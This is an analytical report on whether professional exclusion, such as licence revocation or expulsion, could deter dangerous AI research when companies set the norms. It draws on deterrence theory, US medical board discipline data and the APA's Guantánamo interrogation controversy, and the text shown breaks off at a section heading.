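# Can professional exclusion deter dangerous AI research when companies set the norms?

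## What professional exclusion is and when it could deter

Professional exclusion means shutting a person or organisation out of a profession's work, membership, publications or meetings as a penalty for breaking the profession's norms. For example, a medical board may revoke a surgeon's licence, or a journal may stop accepting papers from a scientist who fabricated data. Exclusion removes someone who might do further harm, and it may also deter colleagues who see it happen.

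Some critics of artificial intelligence hope that professional exclusion could restrain dangerous AI research. The setting is unusual for a profession because a few companies, known as frontier labs, develop most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These companies employ the researchers, control much of what they publish, and write many of the safety rules for their work. Whether exclusion could deter anyone in this setting depends on how it deters people in other fields and how much of that mechanism applies to AI research.

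### Four forms of exclusion

The most severe form of professional exclusion is loss of a licence. A licensing board is a public body that can bar a person from an occupation, so a doctor without a licence cannot lawfully treat patients in that board's territory. A professional association is a voluntary body whose most severe penalty is expulsion. An expelled member loses a title, a network and some reputation, but can usually keep working.

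Researchers also depend on conferences, journals and preprint servers, which are websites where scientists post papers before peer review. The people who run these venues can refuse a paper or ban its author, but they cannot stop the research itself.

Colleagues can shun someone informally, without any institution, by no longer collaborating with them or inviting them, and by advising students to stay away. In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller predicted an extreme version, in which the public comes to see AI research as evil and most researchers leave for other well-paid computing jobs. One commenter objected that the expected benefits of advanced AI give companies a huge incentive to continue. Miller replied that those benefits are speculative, and that a public which had turned against AI would not believe in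 them. Shunning may also drive out the researchers who care most about other people's opinion and leave the work to the rest. Miller compares AI research with fields such as behaviour genetics, which have been stigmatised for decades, and says the people who stayed in them were the disagreeable and thick-skinned ones.

Three other penalties often accompany professional exclusion: dismissal, loss of funding and criminal punishment. Dismissal ends one job, but another employer can hire the person immediately. Loss of funding stops the money but leaves the right to practise intact. A court imposes criminal punishment for breaking the law. US health regulators need these distinctions for their records. *Appendix A* of the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), a confidential federal clearinghouse for reports on health workers, has a glossary with separate entries for licensing boards, professional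 societies, hospital privileges and criminal convictions. In that glossary, "exclusion" means a ban on payment from government health programmes, which this report would class as a loss of funding.

In practice, one penalty often triggers another. One example in the NPDB's guidance on its reporting rules is a society that expels a physician after a conviction for health care fraud. If other physicians then avoid fraud, fear of prison may explain it just as well as fear of expulsion. An example from the same guidance that better isolates exclusion is a society that revokes a physician's membership for giving expert testimony without conducting an evaluation.

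### What counts as dangerous AI research

Dangerous AI research is AI research or development that creates a serious risk of large-scale harm to people outside the project. Most people would accept this definition, but they disagree about which work fits it.

On a narrow view, particular capabilities and uses are what make AI research dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) discusses "dual-use science", research that can serve medicine or the environment but also help someone build a weapon. It concentrates on chemical and biological weapons because their materials are relatively easy to obtain and information about them is widely available. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that controls should target dangerous capabilities, users and actions, since restricting whole fields would hold back medicine, public health and defensive research. It proposes measures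 such as checks on who gets access, screening by companies that supply biological materials, and human approval for high-risk experiments. A profession that took this view would exclude very few people, such as someone who published a working recipe for a pathogen.

The broad view treats frontier AI development itself as the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes the companies as stuck in a race that only coordination among all relevant companies and governments could halt. Browne (2026) argues for prohibiting superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If ordinary work at a frontier lab is the offence, the profession would have to exclude much of the field's elite, including many of the people whose good opinion makes membership worth having.

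Surveys of AI researchers give neither camp a clear majority. In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 answered a question about the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The same paper reports a mean of 50.5% among a self-selected audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the researcher survey. He told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of its questions took the perspective of people who already believe in the threat. In a survey that framed the question differently, reported in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential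 threat of AI?*, only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, compared with 11% for malicious use.

These results are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud next year. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about AI safety may make people more concerned, or concerned people may be more likely to learn about it. Field also warns that rapid progress can make survey results invalid within a few years, which applies to the 2023 figures. And a shared belief about risk isn't enough to create a norm. To exclude a colleague, researchers have to agree that a specific act was wrong, and none of these survey questions covered that.

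### The argument in five premises

The case for exclusion as a deterrent rests on five premises:

1. A shared norm exists. Members of the profession broadly agree that the act is wrong, and they know that others agree.
2. Someone detects breaches of the norm.
3. A body with authority over the person acts on what it learns.
4. Exclusion costs the person a lot.
5. No employer or rival venue makes good the loss.

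If all five conditions hold, a person tempted to break the norm can expect to lose more than they would gain, so they have a reason to refrain. The argument needs every condition. Even a strict board won't deter someone if nobody reports violations, or if that person could easily get an equally good job after being caught.

Several of them may not hold in AI. Outsiders mostly learn about research by reading it, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what their staff could publish around 2022. A former OpenAI employee recalled policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers and blog posts. Authority is also in doubt, as *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that research communities' ethics statements typically lack any enforcement mechanism. It proposes that professional associations adopt binding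 codes that would, for example, require members to refuse military funding or restrict the use of dual-use work. Members would still have to agree on the norm first, since those who disagree about what counts as an offence are unlikely to vote to punish it.

### The condition for deterrence

The premises about detection, authority, cost and replacement can be put as a single inequality. Exclusion deters a person from an act when

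d × s × L × (1 − r) > G

Here d is the chance that someone detects the act, and s is the chance of exclusion if they do. L is the loss from exclusion, in money or its equivalent, including pay, standing and the work itself. r is the share of L that an excluded person can recover through the outside option, meaning the work, pay and standing still available elsewhere. G is the gain from the act beyond what the person could have earned by behaving properly. The shared norm has no separate term because it affects the others. Without it, colleagues do not report, boards do not act, and exclusion carries little shame.

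The inequality is a simple case of a model that the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968 and that Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974) reprints. In that model a person commits an offence if its expected utility is greater than the utility of spending the same time and resources on something else. Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, Y the income from the offence, f the money equivalent of the punishment, and U the function that turns income into satisfaction. For a person who is neutral about risk, U is a straight line and the expression reduces to Y − pf. Such a person refrains when pf is larger than the advantage of the offence over the best alternative. Put d × s for p, L × (1 − r) for f and G for that advantage, and the condition above follows.

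Becker's list of punishments includes restrictions on occupation, alongside fines and prison. Becker notes that offenders who could earn more outside prison generally lose more by being imprisoned. But a person excluded from a profession loses less if their skills are well paid in jobs the profession doesn't control.

This example uses made-up figures to show how the terms combine. A doctor and a researcher would each lose $3 million if exclusion ended their careers and they recovered none of that money.

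| | Doctor | Company AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection, d | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chance of exclusion once detected, s | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Loss from exclusion, L | $3 million | $3 million |
| Share recovered elsewhere, r | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Expected loss | $27,000 | $300 |
| Expected loss if d and s were both 1 | $2.7 million | $150,000 |

The doctor's expected loss is 90 times the researcher's. Better detection accounts for a factor of 2.5, and a higher chance of exclusion once detected accounts for a factor of 2. The remaining factor of 18 comes from the outside option, which is large for the researcher if, as assumed here, companies compete for scarce AI talent and do not care about a professional body's verdict. Even with perfect detection and automatic exclusion, a project worth $200,000 to the researcher in pay and shares would still be worth doing. Shrinking the outside option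 alone would not be enough either. If r fell to 0.1 for the researcher while d and s stayed the same, the expected loss would rise only to $5,400.

### Evidence from crime

Most research on deterrence concerns ordinary crime, and it suggests that penalties that are severe but rare are weak deterrents. Nagin's review, *Deterrence* (2013), found consistent deterrent effects from changes in police presence, but at most a modest effect from lengthening prison sentences that were already long. Tyler, in a review for the research firm NSI (2024), ranks the features of punishment by how much they deter, with likelihood first, speed second and severity last.

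A later chapter by Nagin, also titled *Deterrence*, narrows the finding to the certainty of being caught and describes the studies behind it. In a randomised trial, Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski found that the imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay overdue court fines. Helland and Tabarrok studied California's law imposing 25 years or more for a third serious felony, and found arrest rates about 20% lower among people with two such convictions than among a comparable group with one. Raphael and Ludwig found that much longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Hjalmarsson found that young men who reached the age at which adult courts take over thought jail for car theft was 5.2 percentage points more likely than before, but there was no convincing evidence that they offended less.

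The inequality does not reflect this pattern. It multiplies its terms, so doubling the chance of exclusion has the same effect as doubling the loss. Becker explains the stronger effect of certainty by suggesting that offenders like risk. A small chance of a severe penalty deters such people less than a certain penalty with the same expected loss. For people who dislike risk, severity matters more than certainty, and many professionals may well be among them, since they chose long training and a steady career. But the statistical evidence Becker cites is weak. It comes from comparing US states, a method that Nagin faults because crime and punishment affect each other and because prisoners cannot offend while locked up.

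Nagin offers another explanation, which fits professions better. Being caught also brings informal losses, such as censure from friends and family and lower social and economic standing, and these may far exceed the formal penalty. The inequality leaves these losses out. Suppose that an investigation alone cost the doctor in the example $100,000 in referrals and reputation. With a detection chance of 0.5, that adds $50,000 to the expected loss, nearly twice as much as the threat of losing the licence adds. So an open inquiry could deter misconduct even where boards seldom revoke licences. The same inquiry might do almost no harm to a researcher whose colleagues and managers approve of the work.

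### An experiment with expulsion

Direct evidence on exclusion comes from the laboratory. In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) had 128 Brown University students play a game in groups of 16 for 15 periods. In each period, every player received 10 experimental dollars and chose how much to put into a common account. Each dollar in the account paid 0.2 dollars to every member of the group. Contributing a dollar therefore produced 3.2 dollars for the group but left the contributor 0.8 dollars worse off, so a selfish player would give nothing.

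Without expulsion, the players behaved more and more like that. Contributions started at 67% of what players had, fell to 31% by the third period and ended at 8%. The experimenters then let the same players vote to expel others after each period. If at least half the group voted against someone, that player spent the rest of the game in a second group, with 5 dollars a period and no votes. With these votes, contributions began at 83% and rose to about 98% by the twelfth period. Average earnings also rose, even counting the expelled players.

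The players expelled few people, fewer than three per game on average, and everyone they expelled was the lowest contributor or close to it. The first vote usually removed at least one person, before any warning was possible. In later votes, low contributors often had a warning first, because everyone could see how many votes each person had received. Those who received some votes, but not enough for expulsion, tended to give more in the next period.

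The result is strong evidence that expulsion can deter when all five premises are easily satisfied. Detection was perfect, because the screen listed everyone's contributions, and a vote cost a fraction of a cent. In a fully cooperating group each member earned 32 dollars a period, and a member who kept everything could earn up to 8 dollars more. Expelled members earned only about 5 dollars in each remaining period, so their outside option was worth roughly 16% of a cooperator's income. No second group was competing for the free riders, so the experiment doesn't show whether expulsion would deter them if one were.

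### Why a low rate of exclusion is hard to read

A profession may exclude almost nobody because almost nobody breaks the rules, or because almost nobody enforces them. The experiment included both situations. In the games without voting, nobody was expelled and cooperation collapsed. Another set of players played the expulsion game twice, and in the second game they expelled only 1.25 people on average while contributions reached the maximum for several periods. Both expulsion counts were low, so someone who saw only those counts could not tell in which games cooperation had collapsed.

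The same problem arises with any published count. Two professions with 100,000 members each might both revoke 50 licences a year. In one, 50 members commit a serious offence and all of them lose their licences. In the other, 5,000 do and 1% of them lose theirs. Telling these apart requires a separate measure of how many people offend, from audits or anonymous surveys for example, and a record of what happened to the cases that came to light. Without both, we can't tell whether medical boards revoke few licences because few doctors commit serious offences or because few of those who do lose their licences. Comparing rates between places does not solve the problem because, as Nagin explains about crime, more offending can produce more punishment, while more punishment can reduce offending.

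### Exclusion as a lesson

Exclusion might also deter by teaching. When a respected body expels someone, it tells members, students and employers that the act is unacceptable, and some of them may come to believe it. In Becker's model, an increase in "law-abidingness" through education lowers the number of offences at any given level of punishment. In the inequality, this would appear as a smaller G, because the act itself becomes less appealing. This effect would be useful in AI because a researcher who has come to think a project wrong will turn it down however many companies are hiring. An employer may also be persuaded to change its own practice because a professional body has forbidden members to take part.

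In the last period of the experiment, when no vote would follow, contributions dropped sharply. Cinyabuguma and colleagues conclude that the players had cooperated mainly out of fear, and that relying on the threat had kept them from learning to trust one another. A follow-up, *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, allowed a single expulsion vote after the fifth round. Adding a later vote on punishment raised contributions in the rounds before that vote, which again suggests that people respond more to an upcoming threat than to a past one. But the players were anonymous students in a session of about an hour and a half, and nobody explained to them why free riding was wrong, whereas medical schools have years for that kind of teaching.

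For exclusion to teach researchers a norm, they must also accept the people enforcing it. Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, warns that treating AI capabilities researchers as enemies makes them more likely to dismiss the critics' argument the next time they hear it, even if someone makes it better.

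## Doctors: how often medical boards take away licences

Exclusion should work more easily in medicine than in any other profession. Practising without a licence is illegal, so a doctor who loses one can't just move to a hospital with lower standards. Doctors also train for many years, and few other jobs pay as well.

### From complaint to data bank

Each state has a medical board, and some have a second one for osteopathic doctors, who hold a different medical degree. *About Physician Discipline*, published by the boards' umbrella organisation, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), describes the usual procedure. A case typically begins with a complaint from a patient, a colleague, a hospital, a government agency or another state's board. The board investigates and, if it finds enough evidence, holds a hearing at which the doctor is presumed innocent. When patients face immediate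 harm, for example from a doctor impaired by drugs, the board can suspend the licence before the investigation ends.

A board order may impose a fine, a reprimand, compulsory training, probation or a restriction such as a ban on prescribing. Suspension stops the doctor from practising for a time, and revocation ends the right to practise in that state. Some doctors surrender their licence while the board is still investigating. Doctors can generally ask a state court to review an order they think is wrong.

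A revocation covers only one state, so a doctor who loses a licence there may still be able to practise under another state's licence. According to the *FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2024*, 24% of doctors hold more than one licence. *Communication of COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media by Physicians in the US* describes one doctor who had active licences in two states and suspended or revoked licences in two others.

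Congress tried to close this gap with a 1986 law that led to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), the federal clearinghouse. One aim of the law was to stop incompetent practitioners from moving between states without anyone learning of their record, according to the NPDB's *Data Analysis Tool* (2026). Boards and hospitals must report serious sanctions to the NPDB. Hospitals must also check it when they appoint a doctor and every two years afterwards, but federal law doesn't require boards to check it.

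Some state medical boards make little use of the National Practitioner Data Bank. For $2.50 per doctor a year, a board can receive any new report on an enrolled doctor within 24 hours. In 2023, 32 boards had not enrolled any doctors, according to *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023* (Oshel and Steinbrook, 2024), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen.

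The Federation of State Medical Boards runs its own alert service, which tells a board within 24 hours when another state disciplines one of the board's doctors. Boards often follow each other's decisions. *Medical Board Discipline of Physicians for Spreading Medical Misinformation* (Saver, 2024) analysed 3,128 disciplinary proceedings in the five most populous states. About a sixth of the offences fell into a catch-all category, usually because another state's sanction had automatically triggered the case. A doctor who loses a licence in one state may therefore soon lose the others. No comparable system links companies that hire AI researchers.

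### How many licences boards take away

Oshel and Steinbrook counted 1,196 "serious disciplinary actions" against US doctors in 2023, down from 1,489 in 2017. They included any action with a clear impact on a doctor's ability to practise, so the count covers suspensions, restrictions, refusals to renew a licence, and licences that doctors gave up while under investigation, as well as revocations. They left out probation because boards can't enforce most of its conditions and many of them barely affect the doctor's work.

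The national rate of serious actions fell from 0.92 per 1,000 licensed doctors a year in 2019–2021 to 0.81 in 2021–2023. The number of actions dropped while the number of licences grew by almost 98,000. The pandemic may have disrupted both complaints and hearings, but Oshel and Steinbrook could not isolate its effect.

Revocations are much rarer. MDLinx's *Top disciplinary actions taken by medical boards*, which summarises FSMB data, gives 264 revocations among 8,813 board actions in 2017, or 3%. The US has roughly a million licensed doctors, so about one in 4,000 had a licence revoked that year. That figure understates how many left medicine under pressure, since a doctor who expects to lose a hearing has good reason to surrender the licence first.

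Revocation is also rare in Pennsylvania. The Pennsylvania Department of State (2026) lists 17 revocations by its State Board of Medicine from 2021 to 2025, along with 102 suspensions and 108 voluntary surrenders. The board closed 18,447 cases in those years, or about 1,100 for each revocation.

When Norway's national regulator imposes a serious penalty, it is more likely than American boards to revoke the doctor's licence. *Medical malpractice in Norway* reports 950 disciplinary actions against doctors from 2011 to 2018, of which 269, or 28%, were revocations. More than half of the Norwegian actions were warnings, while the American total includes fines and minor administrative orders, such as those for renewing a licence late, so a fairer comparison leaves out the mild penalties. About two-thirds of Norway's remaining actions were revocations. In the United States, the 264 revocations of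 2017 were less than a fifth of the serious actions that Public Citizen counted that year. American boards rely far more on suspensions, restrictions and surrenders.

### What the gap between Ohio and Indiana shows

From 2021 to 2023, Ohio's medical board took 1.82 serious disciplinary actions per 1,000 doctors a year, while neighbouring Indiana's took 0.17. In 2023, Ohio's board took 88 such actions and Indiana's took 6. Oshel and Steinbrook see no reason to think doctors behave worse in one state than in another, so they attribute the whole difference to the boards.

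That assumption is hard to test, but changes within a state support it. Indiana's count fell from 22 in 2018 to 4 in 2021. Doctors' conduct is very unlikely to have improved that much in three years, so the board probably changed how it handled or reported cases.

Public Citizen's figures come from the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), and Pennsylvania's case suggests that they depend a good deal on whether boards report their actions to it. The figures show no serious actions by Pennsylvania's main medical board in 2023, and the data bank confirmed that the board had reported none. But the state's own table for that year lists 33 revocations, suspensions and surrenders.

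| Pennsylvania, main medical board | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocations (state's count) | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Suspensions, excluding stayed ones | 27 | 17 | 17 |
| Voluntary surrenders | 30 | 10 | 11 |
| Total of these three | 61 | 29 | 33 |
| Serious actions (Oshel and Steinbrook) | 30 | 13 | 0 |

The state's count may include other health workers whom the board licenses, such as physician assistants, and some of the surrenders may not have met Public Citizen's definition. Those differences could explain why the state's totals are about twice as high in 2021 and 2022, but they don't explain a fall to zero in 2023. Indiana's very low rate may also be partly due to missing reports.

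Public Citizen also divides by the number of licensed doctors, whether or not they treat patients in that state. A state where many licence holders work elsewhere or don't see patients will therefore look more lenient than it is. Oshel chose this measure partly because counts of practising doctors are unreliable, according to MDedge's *National Practitioner Data Bank should go public, group says*.

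A few cases can also move a small board sharply up the rankings. *Georgia medical board among weakest in nation* (Teegardin, 2026) reports that Alaska, Ohio and Alabama are at the top of Public Citizen's newest ranking, for 2023–2025, and Indiana is still last. Alaska took one serious action in 2020 and eight in 2023. The 2024 ranking excluded boards with fewer than 5,000 licensed doctors for this reason.

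None of these problems seems large enough to explain an elevenfold gap, so Ohio's board is very probably stricter than Indiana's. But we can't tell from the rates which board is closer to the right level, or whether doctors in Ohio behave better because they fear their board. Kentucky's board had an even higher rate than Ohio's, at 2.29 in 2017–2019.

A better test starts with doctors whom hospitals have already found dangerous. Hospitals must report to the NPDB when they restrict a doctor's "clinical privileges" (permission to treat patients there) for more than 30 days. Oshel and Steinbrook found 17,054 doctors with such a report. Only 51.8% of them had ever faced any action by a licensing board, even a reprimand. Among the 933 whose peers had judged them an immediate threat to health or safety, the share was only slightly higher, at 54.1%.

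Here hospitals identify the problem doctors and medical boards decide whether to discipline them, so a low rate of discipline can't simply mean that doctors behaved well. Hospitals may sometimes act too harshly or for reasons of internal politics, but it's hard to believe they were wrong about nearly half of the doctors they considered an immediate danger.

Oshel and Steinbrook offer a second, weaker test of this kind. Of 9,837 doctors with five or more malpractice payments since 1990, 75% had never faced licensing action. The FSMB warns that insurers sometimes settle claims regardless of merit, and that doctors in some specialties face more claims. Still, these doctors' records are worse than those of over 99% of doctors who have practised since 1990.

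### Misinformation and harm to the public

Saver's study counted the offences that boards punished in California, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania from January 2020 to May 2023, and in Texas until March 2022. Research assistants with legal training read the documents in each case and recorded every reason for discipline. The 3,128 proceedings involved 6,655 offences. Negligence or incompetence in patient care made up 28.7% of the offences, poor record-keeping 14.9% and inappropriate prescribing 13.5%.

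Six offences, or 0.1%, involved spreading medical misinformation to the public, and 21 involved giving misinformation to a doctor's own patients. Boards revoked no licences in either group, although one Californian doctor surrendered theirs while under investigation. Yet in July 2021 the FSMB had warned doctors that they risked discipline for spreading falsehoods about COVID-19 vaccines, and about two-thirds of boards had reported a rise in complaints about COVID-19 misinformation.

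Boards elsewhere were occasionally tougher. *Medical boards disciplined 8 physicians in 1 year over misinformation*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cites an FSMB count in which penalties ranged from suspension to revocation. But *Communication of COVID-19 Misinformation* identified 50 current or former licence holders who had spread false claims online, and 44 of them still held an active licence in at least one state.

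Saver's explanation begins with complaints, which prompt most board investigations and come mainly from patients and their families. A patient who wakes up from surgery with an unexpected injury knows that something went wrong, but someone who believed a false claim about vaccines may never find out. The harm from a doctor's public statement also spreads over many people, and any one illness is hard to trace back to that doctor. Boards with little money prefer cases they can prove.

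The case of Simone Gold, who founded the anti-vaccine group America's Frontline Doctors, illustrates the preference. Gold promoted discredited COVID-19 treatments for years without being sanctioned. California's board made her licence inactive only after she pleaded guilty to a federal misdemeanour for taking part in the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

Some experts think boards are right to hold back. In a commentary on the study, Megan Ranney, of Yale's public health school, and Lawrence Gostin, of Georgetown's law school, argued that boards should punish only doctors who, in their professional role, repeatedly and egregiously spread verifiably false and potentially harmful claims, according to CIDRAP's *Medical boards almost never discipline doctors who peddle false COVID claims*. They worry about free speech, and legal protections for speech also limit what boards can do. Even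 under their standard, a doctor with a huge audience and a long record of false claims could lose a licence, but no such doctor in Saver's five states did.

The same obstacles would be worse for dangerous AI research. It might harm millions of people, but the harm might be years away, and nobody can complain of an injury that hasn't happened yet. Proof would also be difficult. Saver notes that boards struggle to show that a claim about a new disease is false while the evidence is still thin, and experts disagree far more about the risks of advanced AI.

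But boards do punish conduct that hasn't hurt anyone yet. Poor record-keeping, which seldom injures a patient by itself, was the third most common category in Saver's data. A board can prove it from the doctor's own files, and inappropriate prescribing often leaves similar evidence. In both cases, the doctor has a specific duty and a document shows whether they met it. A profession that wanted to deter dangerous AI research would probably do better with a narrow duty, such as recording the results of a required safety test before a model's release, than with a general ban on endangering the public. Someone outside the company would still need to see the records.

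### Doctors at executions

Executions are a case where a profession condemns an act that the state wants done. Most US death-penalty states use lethal injection, which calls for medical skills such as finding a vein and monitoring vital signs. The American Medical Association (AMA), a voluntary body, says in its code of ethics that doctors must not take part in executions. The ban covers giving the drugs, choosing injection sites, monitoring the prisoner and advising those who carry out the injection. A doctor may certify the death once someone else has declared it. The AMA can expel a member who breaks the rule, but it can't take away a licence.

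In January 2007 North Carolina's medical board announced that it might discipline doctors who did anything to assist an execution, though merely being present would not count as an offence. The state's prison department sued, arguing that the threat left it unable to find a doctor who would take part. In 2009 the North Carolina Supreme Court ruled against the board. State law required a doctor to attend executions, and the court held that a board created by the legislature could not punish doctors for work the legislature required.

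The ethical rule against doctors taking part in executions is clear and well known, but no US doctor is known to have lost a licence for breaking it. Several states have laws that protect doctors who take part from their medical boards.

Even so, the North Carolina board seems to have deterred doctors for a while without punishing anyone. According to the prison department, the board's credible threat to doctors' licences was enough to keep them away from executions, and the state carried out none while the dispute lasted. Other lawsuits were also holding up executions, so the board's share of the effect is uncertain. The episode still fits the earlier point that a low number of exclusions is consistent with either strong deterrence or none. The board revoked no licences over executions either before the ruling, when doctors had reason to fear losing them, or afterwards, when they had very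 little.

### Why boards exclude so few doctors

The Hospitalist, reporting on an earlier ranking, said Oshel blamed weak enforcement on inadequate budgets and on boards dominated by doctors. Saver also blames pressure from state legislatures and the boards' reliance on complaints. These explanations are compatible, but the evidence for them varies in strength.

Complaints are a poor way to detect misconduct when the people who know about it have reasons to keep quiet. In a 2024 survey by the medical website Medscape, patients and their families had prompted 34% of investigations and other doctors had prompted 24% (*25% of physicians have faced a medical board investigation at least once*, Becker's ASC Review). Oshel and Steinbrook say that some hospitals let a doctor resign just before an investigation begins, so that the hospital has nothing to report to the NPDB. The hospital avoids trouble,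 but the doctor's next employer doesn't find out about the problem. An AI company that discovers a breach by one of its researchers would have a similar reason to deal with it quietly.

A shortage of money limits some boards. Georgia's board has the second-lowest rate in the newest ranking, averaging 13.3 serious actions a year for about 55,000 licensed doctors. Its director told Teegardin that a shortage of legal and investigative staff had created a backlog, and that the board would ask for 25 new positions. The state spends a significant part of the fees it collects from doctors on other things. *Underfunded Georgia medical board does little to stop doctors*, by Teegardin, Robbins and Quinton (2026), reports that a state audit had recommended letting the board keep the money, but lawmakers largely ignored the audit's advice on funding.

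The North Carolina Medical Board's workload is also rising. It now opens over 70% more investigations a year than in 2020, according to its *2025 NC Medical Board Annual Report* (2026). In *Arizona Medical Board's slow response endangers patients*, Fischer (2026) writes that a report found the board's slow handling of complaints put patients at risk.

The charge that doctors protect their colleagues is harder to prove. Doctors hold 13 of the 15 seats on Georgia's board. According to the Federation of State Medical Boards, as cited in the Arizona Medical Board's minutes (2025), no medical board in the country has more public members than professional ones. A member of the Arizona board moved that it oppose a bill that would have given public members the majority. The profession's lobbying has also tended to protect doctors, and in 1993 the American Medical Association called for the abolition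 of the National Practitioner Data Bank.

However, if professionals hold at least half the seats on every board, their presence can't by itself explain why Ohio's board is so much stricter than Indiana's. The hospital reports that boards often failed to act on came largely from doctors judging their peers, so many doctors are evidently willing to act against a dangerous colleague. It seems more plausible that board members hesitate to take away a licence because doing so ends a career, which a hospital's decision usually doesn't.

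Legislatures can also weaken a board that is willing to act. Tennessee lawmakers threatened to dismantle their state's board after it warned doctors about COVID-19 misinformation, and Becker's Hospital Review reported that a dozen states were moving to curb boards' powers over such misinformation. In 2024 New Hampshire's legislature passed a bill to raise the standard of proof from "preponderance of the evidence" (more likely than not) to "clear and convincing" evidence. The North Carolina court's ruling on executions was also based on the fact that a board has only the powers a legislature gives it.

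The boards reply that critics are using the wrong measure. In Medical Economics' *Report on state-level physician discipline may be misleading* (2023), an FSMB spokesman argued that reprimands and fines are often enough to stop bad behaviour before it gets worse, and that public data don't always show this. Retraining a careless doctor may well protect patients better than losing that doctor, especially where doctors are scarce. Hearings and a presumption of innocence also prevent boards from ruining people over false complaints. The FSMB agrees with Public Citizen that boards need more money.

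This is a fair criticism of the state rankings. It doesn't apply to the figures on doctors whom hospitals had restricted, because those figures count every licensing action in the data bank, including reprimands. Boards did nothing about hundreds of "immediate threat" doctors, unless they dealt with them through private letters.

Due process doesn't explain the longest delays either. *An OB-GYN Was Repeatedly Accused of Sexual Misconduct* (Hiruko, 2026) reports that four patients in Washington State complained of sexual misconduct by the same obstetrician between January 2022 and 2024, and that the board filed formal charges only in April 2025. A fifth patient complained about a visit in February 2025. The accusations may prove unfounded, but boards have the power of emergency suspension so that they can protect patients while they investigate.

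The defence is strongest on deterrence, because an investigation can frighten doctors even if it ends without a sanction. Nearly one doctor in four in the Medscape survey had faced at least one investigation. Complaints had a large effect on how 24% of doctors dealt with patients, and a small effect for another 38%. This fits Nagin's argument that being caught has unwelcome consequences beyond the formal penalty. It is less clear that the fear improves care, since worried doctors may become more careful or may just avoid difficult patients.

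## Psychologists: expulsion and the Guantánamo interrogations

Unlike a medical board, which can end a doctor's career, a professional association can only expel a member. The American Psychological Association (APA) faced this limit after 2001, when psychologists helped the CIA and the US military interrogate prisoners at Guantánamo Bay and in secret CIA prisons. Critics inside and outside the APA accused some of its members of taking part in torture and wanted the association to punish them. The government, which paid these psychologists, wanted the work to continue.

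### What the association could do to a member

The association had about 122,500 members in 2015, and roughly 7% of them worked with or for the Defense Department, according to Psychiatric News. Anyone could file a complaint about a member, and Ethics Office staff looked at it first. If they and the chair of the Ethics Committee agreed to open a formal case, the ten-person committee could recommend a reprimand, censure or expulsion to the board of directors. APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) also allows the association to notify other bodies, which may impose their own penalties. The association cannot take away the state licence that lets a psychologist practise, and it has no power to demand documents or testimony.

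There is no public count of how many members APA expels each year. APA shows its notices of expulsions, and of resignations during an investigation, only to current members. *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015), which APA commissioned from a law firm, found that the Ethics Committee investigated about 50 complaints a year from 1995 to 2000 but only two a year by the time of the review. These figures set an upper limit on expulsions that followed an investigation, but members who had lost a licence could also face automatic expulsion, so the total may be higher.

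Licensing boards were far more active. ASPPB, the umbrella body for psychology boards in the United States and Canada, recorded 26 license revocations in 2013 and 2014 combined. It recorded 12 in 2025 (ASPPB, 2026).

The association had deliberately cut its caseload. In the 1990s members complained that the Ethics Office was too aggressive, and in 2000 the board hired a new director, Stephen Behnke, who put education first. Behnke told Hoffman and colleagues that the board wanted a "kinder, gentler" process. The board also began to let members end investigations into their conduct by resigning.

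Investigators read whatever the complainant and the accused sent in. The rules allowed them to interview witnesses, but none of them could recall doing so. Behnke and the deputy director said the office was too small to do more, but one investigator had cut back to three days a week and eventually resigned because there was "nothing to do".

### A task force drawn from the employer

In June 2005 a task force of the American Psychological Association met for three days to decide what psychologists could ethically do in national security work. Eidelson (2015) writes in *No Cause for Action* that most of its members came from the military and intelligence agencies, some from chains of command where abuse had allegedly taken place. The task force concluded that psychologists could ethically advise interrogators. Within a week, the association's board adopted the task force's twelve guidelines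 as policy in an emergency vote that bypassed the governing council.

The guidelines barred psychologists from taking part in torture or in cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. But the Bush administration had defined torture very narrowly, as the association's officials knew, and the guidelines did not rule out specific techniques such as stress positions or sleep deprivation. According to Hoffman and colleagues, an earlier draft would have restricted techniques that intentionally caused psychological distress. The final version instead used wording, handwritten by a Defense Department member of the task force, that contained no such restriction.

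The association's ethics code also gave psychologists a possible excuse. A 2002 revision allowed them to follow the law or a military order if they could not resolve its conflict with the code. Critics called this the "Nuremberg defence". Hoffman and colleagues found that the drafters had proposed the clause in October 2000, before the September 2001 attacks, mainly to protect psychologists who received subpoenas for patients' records. The association's council asked for a review of the clause in 2005, but Behnke obstructed the change, and the association ruled it out as a defence for violating human rights only in 2010.

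So the profession shared only a very general norm. Psychologists agreed that torture was wrong, but no rule settled whether they could recommend keeping a prisoner awake for 20 hours.

### James Mitchell resigns

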